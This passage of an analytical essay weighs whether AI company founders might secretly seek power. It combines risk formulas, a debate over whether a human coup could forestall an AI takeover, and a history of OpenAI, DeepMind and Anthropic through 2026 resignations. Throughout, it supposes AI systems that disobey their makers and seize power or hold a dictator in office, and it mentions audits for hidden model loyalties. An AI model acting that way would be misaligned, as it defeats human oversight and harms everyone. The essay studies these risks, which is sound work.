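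However, a safe Singularity also has to leave people free. If we count contented dependence on one man as a ruined outcome, h is close to 1 for any founder who intends to stay in control. With s still at 0.1 and a at 0.9, motive would then add about 0.09 to the risk, almost as much as the 0.1 from error. People may disagree about selfish founders largely because they disagree about whether such dependence counts as ruin.

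The summary of *AI-enabled coups* says that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI doing so. It adds that the problem would deserve attention even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad, because so few people work on it. A commenter replied that if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad, a coup might be the best thing that could happen, because it would end the race between developers, which causes most of the danger from AI itself. He argued that if a human takeover destroyed 10% of the value of the future and an AI takeover destroyed all of it, a coup that prevented an AI takeover would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. He believed that most people who had thought a lot about AI risk would put the chance higher than that, though he did not cite a survey.

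This argument assumes that coups would happen in worlds where they are needed to prevent an AI takeover. Another participant thought the opposite more likely. A coup succeeds only if the AI takes power and then hands it to whoever gave the order. An AI that does this is probably under good control already, so there was already little danger of an AI takeover.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI would disobey its makers and take over. Without a coup, the expected loss is 30% of the future's value. Now suppose that somebody always attempts a coup. If the AI is disobedient, we still lose everything. If it is obedient, which has a 70% chance, the coup succeeds and we lose 10%. The expected loss rises to 37%. The commenter's argument works only if the coup stops a race that would have later produced a disobedient AI. The participants disagreed about how likely that was, partly because a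 coup in one country might leave the race between countries as reckless as before. They also disagreed about how to classify a dictator whom the AI keeps in office only while he is useful to it.

A defender of the report agreed that safeguards against human takeover could in principle make an AI takeover more likely, and that people should watch for this. But he did not think the safeguards would usually have this effect. Auditors who look for secret loyalty to a founder may also discover that a model has dangerous aims of its own.

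### When selfishness causes error

The formula treats a and s as independent, which means selfish makers lose control of their AI as often as honest ones. *AI-enabled coups* gives a reason to doubt this. Someone who attempts a coup has to trust his AI systems with a great deal of power, and he cannot easily use other people to keep the systems in check, because most people oppose what he is doing. If the systems have aims of their own, he has given them an excellent chance to pursue them.

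A concealed egoist has the same trouble long before any coup, because he can ask colleagues to look for mistakes in most of the design but not in the part that makes the AI serve him. He may also be in more of a hurry than an honest founder, since he loses the prize if a rival finishes first.

To allow for this, let a be the chance that an AI does what its makers intend when they are honest, and b the same chance when they are selfish. The total risk becomes

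total risk = (1 − s) × (1 − a) + s × [(1 − b) + b × h]

Suppose honest makers succeed in controlling their AI 90% of the time and selfish makers only 60% of the time, with s at 0.1 and h at 0.5 as before. The total risk is 16%. If every maker were honest, it would be 10%, so selfishness adds six percentage points instead of the 4.5 in the table. Three of those points come from selfish makers who control their AI and ruin the outcome by getting what they want, and the other three come from the extra accidents that happen because selfish makers lose control more often.

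If control is poor to begin with, secrecy and haste make little difference. With a at 0.1 and b at 0.05, selfishness adds 0.75 percentage points to a risk that is already 90%. The connection also matters less when h is high, since an accident adds no harm if the egoist would have ruined the outcome anyway.

Selfish makers could also be more careful than honest ones. An egoist who expects to live for millions of years has a lot to lose by dying in an accident, and den Otter was far more reluctant than Yudkowsky to switch on a superintelligent AI. An altruist may hurry more than a patient egoist if he believes that people are dying every day he delays, or that a reckless rival is close behind. If selfish makers kept control 95% of the time and honest ones 90%, selfishness would add about 4.3 points, slightly less than in the original calculation. And if h were below about 5%, a project run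 by a careful and fairly kind egoist would be safer than one run by an honest altruist.

That egoist is unlikely to be hiding his aims, though, unless his caution makes up for having nobody to check his work. Den Otter was open about his aims, so he could have asked anyone on the Extropians list to look for flaws in his plans, and people there did so without being asked.

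## What the record of the AI companies shows

Several people who took part in or followed the early arguments later founded or funded the companies that now build the most capable AI. None of them published their private calculations as den Otter did, but a lawsuit has exposed emails and a diary from OpenAI's early years. Employees who resigned in 2026 have also described what they saw at OpenAI and Anthropic.

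### From the mailing lists to the companies

Shane Legg posted on SL4 and worked for Goertzel's company Webmind around 2000. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, he wrote that if anything ever approached absolute power, "a superintelligent machine would come close". SIAI began holding the Singularity Summit, a conference, in 2006 with support from the investor Peter Thiel. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke there in 2010, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, and Thiel became one of the company's first backers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donated to SIAI, also invested in DeepMind and led the first large investment in Anthropic in 2021. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

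Many of these people had therefore heard the warnings before they had anything to sell. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes a similar point against the theory that AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share price, distract from present harms or get smaller rivals banned. He argues that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without these motives are just as worried. In February 2015, for example, three months before he proposed OpenAI to Elon Musk, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly permanent.

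This makes it hard to believe that the founders invented the danger, but it is much weaker evidence that they are altruists. Den Otter, for example, sincerely feared superintelligent AI and concluded that he had better be the one with the power.

The main explanations of how founders behave lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Founders' private papers | Limits on founders' control | Companies with different founders |
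|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed selfish aims | Plans for private gain from the start, if he writes anything down | He accepts only limits he expects to escape | Behave differently, depending on who is in charge |
| Sincere aims that drift | Early papers match the public mission, and later ones contain more excuses | He accepts limits early and loosens them when they begin to hurt | Drift at different times, as each founder gains power |
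| Competition outweighs motives | Constant attention to rivals | He drops limits when a rival might overtake him | Make similar changes under similar pressure |

An episode that fits one of these explanations rarely rules out the others, because competition strongly tempts sincere founders to compromise their stated mission and also gives selfish founders an excellent excuse for doing so.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

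On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested that the technology belong to the world through a nonprofit, and that the people working on it get "startup-like compensation" if it succeeded. A month later, he proposed that five people should govern it, and Musk agreed.

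That December, OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit research company that aimed to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its certificate of incorporation, it ruled out private gain for any person and promised to try to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable".

Three weeks later, the founders privately discussed how long OpenAI should share its research openly. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote in response to an essay about a hard takeoff that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help somebody unscrupulous with a lot of computers to build the unsafe kind. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term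 "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to his message.

This was a small deception of the people OpenAI was recruiting, if they took its openness for a lasting principle. The plan stayed private for eight years, until OpenAI published the emails in March 2024 in reply to Musk's first lawsuit. But Sutskever told colleagues, whom he had no need to mislead, that the reason for becoming less open later was the safety of the world. The exchange shows that sincere people will hide part of a plan from the staff they want to attract, so a hidden plan is weaker evidence of selfishness than it seems.

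By 2017 the founders had realised they would need billions of dollars for computers, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded to have a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive, and said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Musk wrote at the time that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew.

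On 20 September, Sutskever and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman rejected Musk's structure, telling him that it gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI). He had told them he did not want such control, but the negotiation had shown them that it mattered a great deal to him. Musk feared that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, and they told him it was unwise to create a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

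In the same email, they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. They did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, since his stated reasons had changed. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how AGI connected to his political goals. No earlier document comes so close to expressing the worry about developers who hide selfish aims. The people who wrote it had worked with both men and still could not tell what either man wanted.

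Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to remaining a nonprofit. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. Altman said he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk left the board in February 2018, after proposing that OpenAI attach itself to his car company, Tesla. That December he gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant next to Google without a dramatic change in its resources, and said it needed billions of dollars a year.

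Brockman also kept a diary, which Musk's lawyers obtained. In 2017 he wondered, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November he wrote that he did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI answered in January 2026 that Musk had quoted the diary selectively and had himself agreed in 2017 that a for-profit should be the next step.

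Brockman's diary shows that he thought about becoming rich, as most people in his position would, and that he worried about misleading Musk. It does not show that he joined OpenAI for money or put money ahead of the mission when he had to choose. A founder who had already decided to deceive people would also be less likely to write that he would be lying.

These papers are strong evidence against the idea that the founders jointly planned from the start to keep AI for themselves. In private, they argued at length about how to stop any one person from doing so. The emails don't rule out that one founder intended it and kept quiet, and by 2017 two of them had begun to wonder whether one of them did. The emails also support the competition explanation, because fear of Google appears in both Altman's first proposal and Musk's reasons for leaving.

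### The board that dismissed Altman

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI said that its primary duty was to humanity and promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. In March 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that it controlled. OpenAI said it did this because it needed to invest billions in computers and talented staff. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Altman took no shares and later told the US Senate that he ran the company because he loved the work.

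OpenAI directors who held no shares could dismiss Sam Altman, the kind of limit that would in principle protect the public from a selfish founder. They dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

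The staff may have believed in Altman or in the company's work. They also had money at stake in a planned share sale that would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Whatever their reasons, the board could not use its legal power to remove Altman without losing the company, which confirmed the earlier doubt about commitments that an egoist expects to escape.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever voted for the dismissal but then supported Altman's return. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, lawyers questioned him about a 52-page memo he had sent the independent directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that much of his material came from another executive, Mira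 Murati.

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman said he should have handled a disagreement with one director with more grace and care. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders have had to rely on its summary.

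If Altman misled his directors, his motive would still be unclear. A chief executive might hide things from a board to gain power, to win a race he believed the world needed him to win, or to avoid an unpleasant argument. The episode weighs against the view that a nonprofit board can remove a founder whenever it stops trusting him. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, concluded in *The Economist* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

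In May 2024, *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the threat to take back shares and was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI this power. He may have signed them without reading them closely. But for several years, anyone who left OpenAI knowing something damaging had a large financial reason to keep quiet, so former employees' silence during that period is poor evidence that they had nothing damaging to report.

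### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of the business. It withdrew that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and objections from former employees and others. On 28 October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received the right to appoint the company's directors and about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest, but Altman received no shares.

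OpenAI removed the caps on investors' returns. If the caps had totaled $1 trillion and OpenAI earned its owners $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old arrangement. With a 26% share, it would receive $2.6 trillion. The nonprofit also has a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow the gap. The caps mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, which is also when a promise to share the gains would matter most.

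OpenAI said it needed ordinary shares to raise the money its mission required. It was under real pressure, because the Japanese investor SoftBank had made part of a very large investment conditional on a restructuring. The attorneys general also obtained concessions: a safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders on safety questions. But largely the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, which weakens this check.

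We would expect a founder who secretly wanted money to take shares, so Altman's lack of them is evidence against that motive, but it is little evidence against a desire for power or status. We would expect sincere people to loosen the profit caps if they found their old promise too hard to keep, and we would expect the same of a company that has to raise as much money as its rivals. An egoist waiting for a chance to drop the promise would have welcomed the change too, but the restructuring can be explained without assuming one.

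### What Musk's lawsuit settled

When Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, he had already founded a rival company, xAI, and so had a commercial interest in the outcome. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. According to Semafor, Musk's side said Altman "stole a charity", and OpenAI's side called the lawsuit "a case of sour grapes". Fortune (2026) reported that Musk wanted the for-profit structure unwound and $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust. NPR reported that he also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman (Ruwitch, 2026).

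In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that there was enough evidence for a jury to hear Musk's case against OpenAI, which meant only that a reasonable jury could find for him. After a three-week trial, nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found on 18 May that he had filed too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, who accepted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. She also dismissed a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its promises.

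Because Musk's claims were filed too late, the jurors did not consider the question most relevant here, which was whether OpenAI's co-founders had misused his donations and broken promises to him in order to enrich themselves, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. They had heard hours of testimony about Altman's integrity. Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, responded to the verdict with one word, "Appeal", but IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* reports that his team told the court it was preserving its right to appeal and had not yet decided how to proceed.

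OpenAI therefore won the case, but no court ruled on whether its founders' motives were honest or were as Musk described them. The finding on timing does suggest that, whatever the founders intended, they did not hide their largest change of structure. OpenAI publicly announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, five years before Musk sued over it.

The lawsuit was also an unusually good test of whether a hidden plan would be discovered. It gave a motivated opponent access to years of private messages, and he found awkward passages but no record of a plan to take a superintelligence for private use. Each side also produced evidence that the other had wanted too much control. However, the search could not have revealed intentions that a founder never wrote down or shared, and few founders will face one like it.

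### DeepMind's search for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to limit their owner's power. When Google bought the company in 2014, it promised them an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. Google never published the board's membership. For several years the founders negotiated for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had argued no single company should control powerful AI, and that the talks had ended without an agreement.

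Google had a strong position in these talks because it was funding DeepMind, which lost £477 million in 2019. Google wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to use AI for weapons. Hassabis and a colleague, James Manyika, defended the change by saying that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it.

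The founders spent years asking for outside oversight, which suggests that they were not planning to keep AI for themselves, although an ambitious founder might have asked for the same thing because independence from Google would also have brought more power. The episode shows more clearly that the founders' motives mattered less than the owner's money, much as Hibbard predicted in 2003.

### Anthropic's safeguards

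Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They said they wanted to do safety research on the most advanced models and to put more weight on safety as they built them. In a 2025 interview, Amodei gave a reason for leaving that was closer to the old argument. He said that a company's leaders need to be trustworthy people with sincere motives, and that working for someone without such motives would only contribute to something bad. He is a competitor of OpenAI, and he offered no evidence about any particular person.

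OpenAI's founders feared Hassabis, and some of OpenAI's staff later lost confidence in the company. Each time, the people who distrusted a project's leaders started another project. Suspicion of hidden selfish aims has therefore added competitors to the race, even if nobody involved had such aims.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with an unusual extra check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a small group of people who own no shares in the company and choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called this a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. A selfish founder could also use it to escape the trust's oversight, but would need the support of many other shareholders.

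Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* reports that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and it names AI companies themselves as a source of danger. A founder with $10 billion who keeps the pledge still has $2 billion. On the logarithmic scale that made sharing the Solar System attractive, his fortune falls only from 10 to 9.3. If the founders carry it out, the pledge is good evidence that they do not simply want as much money as possible, but a founder who wanted power could keep the pledge without giving up any power.

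Anthropic weakened another promise in 2026 when it removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, had told *Time* in February that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop while competitors were blazing ahead. OpenAI had similarly changed its safety policy in April 2025 to let itself relax some requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Within about a year, three companies with different founders and legal structures had loosened public commitments and pointed to competitors.

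That is the strongest evidence for the view that competition outweighs motives, but competition cannot fully explain how the companies behave. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Altman said that the agreement respected the same two limits, so the companies may have differed less over principles than over what they would accept as a guarantee. Still, they responded differently to the same customer in the same week.

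Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with taking bold stands that required substantial sacrifices, and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers it inadequate. He thinks how one judges Anthropic depends on how difficult the problems are. In his view, its approach could succeed if they mainly require competence and good intentions, but the outlook is grim for everyone if they require much more.

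By 27 October 2026, Anthropic had filed the prospectus that American companies need before selling shares to the public. It acknowledges existential risks from AI, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic had a legal reason to be accurate. However, lawyers also list remote dangers in these documents to protect the company if something goes wrong. The acknowledgement shows that Anthropic told investors much the same thing it had told the public. It doesn't show what the founders would do with a superintelligence, and a public listing will bring in more shareholders who expect a profit.

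### The resignations of 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on the early stage of training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

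Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everybody by the end of the decade, and that this was no marketing stunt. Antonin (2026) reports in *Good people refuse to do bad things* that Coxon left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and that he told *The Wall Street Journal* Anthropic's safety work was sincere. He complained that people under pressure to race have to cut corners, but he did not accuse anyone of a selfish plot.

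Neither company immediately answered reporters' requests for comment. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI follow human intentions, gave a public reply, speaking for himself. He agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but that it did not yet have a plan for controlling AI more capable than people. He considered the risk from current models low.

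Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, and Hubinger had been his manager. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton vouched for Hubinger's sincerity because Hubinger had worked on these problems long before there was money in them. Benton wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified by what they were building. He said they felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He thought that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, and that companies that agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law. He also warned that a company could lose control of its AI without the public ever knowing.

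David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he blamed OpenAI's culture of sprinting from one launch to the next, rather than a missing rule. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted laboratories to work more like nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, and it had paused some training at about the time he left.

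All three men had worked inside the companies, and Coxon had given up money to speak. They described frightened, mostly sincere people becoming careless under the pressure of a race. Their accounts support the competition explanation and also fit drift, because a culture can change without anyone deciding to change it. They are only weak evidence against concealed egoism at the top. If a founder were a concealed egoist and each departing employee had a one-in-ten chance of having noticed, there would still be about a 73% chance that none of the three had. Their silence should therefore reduce our suspicion of him by only about a quarter.

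### Whether safety-minded people should leave

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, asked people at these companies who put safety first to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he began by admitting that he had long played down colleagues' warnings and believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He called this motivated reasoning, and his account is unusually direct testimony about the kind of self-deception that von Hippel and Trivers described.

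Bengio reported that the chief executives Altman and Amodei had recently given speeches to the United Nations Security Council very similar to his own. Altman said in his speech that "we have a choice in front of us". Bengio did not accuse them of lying about the danger, but he thought they were not acting like leaders who really believed what they said. They faced constraints from shareholders, the pursuit of profit and the race they thought they were in. Each American company also claimed to be the only one that would use the technology morally. Bengio rejected these arguments and said that none of the companies was ready to build AI safely.

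He accepted that employees had real reasons to stay, especially their access to information and resources. Joe Carlsmith had taken that side a year earlier in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), where he explained that he was leaving a charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and the document that describes it. A person who worries about selfish founders might reasonably want that job if programmers can give an AI values that resist misuse.

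An example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a careful company has a one-in-four chance of building the first superintelligence, and that the risk of disaster is 20% if it does and 30% if a rival does. If the company closed, the total risk would be 30%. If it stays in the race, the total is 27.5%. But if its presence makes everyone hurry and adds three percentage points to every project's risk, the total rises to 30.5%, and the world would be safer without it. An employee who believes he makes his company more careful can do a similar calculation about himself, and has the same reason to underestimate how much he speeds it up.

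The calculation also depends on whether the company really is the careful one. If every company believes this of itself, most of them are wrong, like the people around Hanson's ring. A sincere founder and staff might stay in the race for years because of that mistake. Coxon told *Time* that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control.

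Bengio also has a stake in this, because he wants people to join organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025. He said that having no shareholders left it free to run its own race to avoid losing control of AI. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he had a plan to secure billions more. OpenAI also began as a nonprofit with no need to make money, and the need for billions first divided its founders. If governments provide the money, LawZero may avoid OpenAI's dependence on investors, but it will depend on governments instead.
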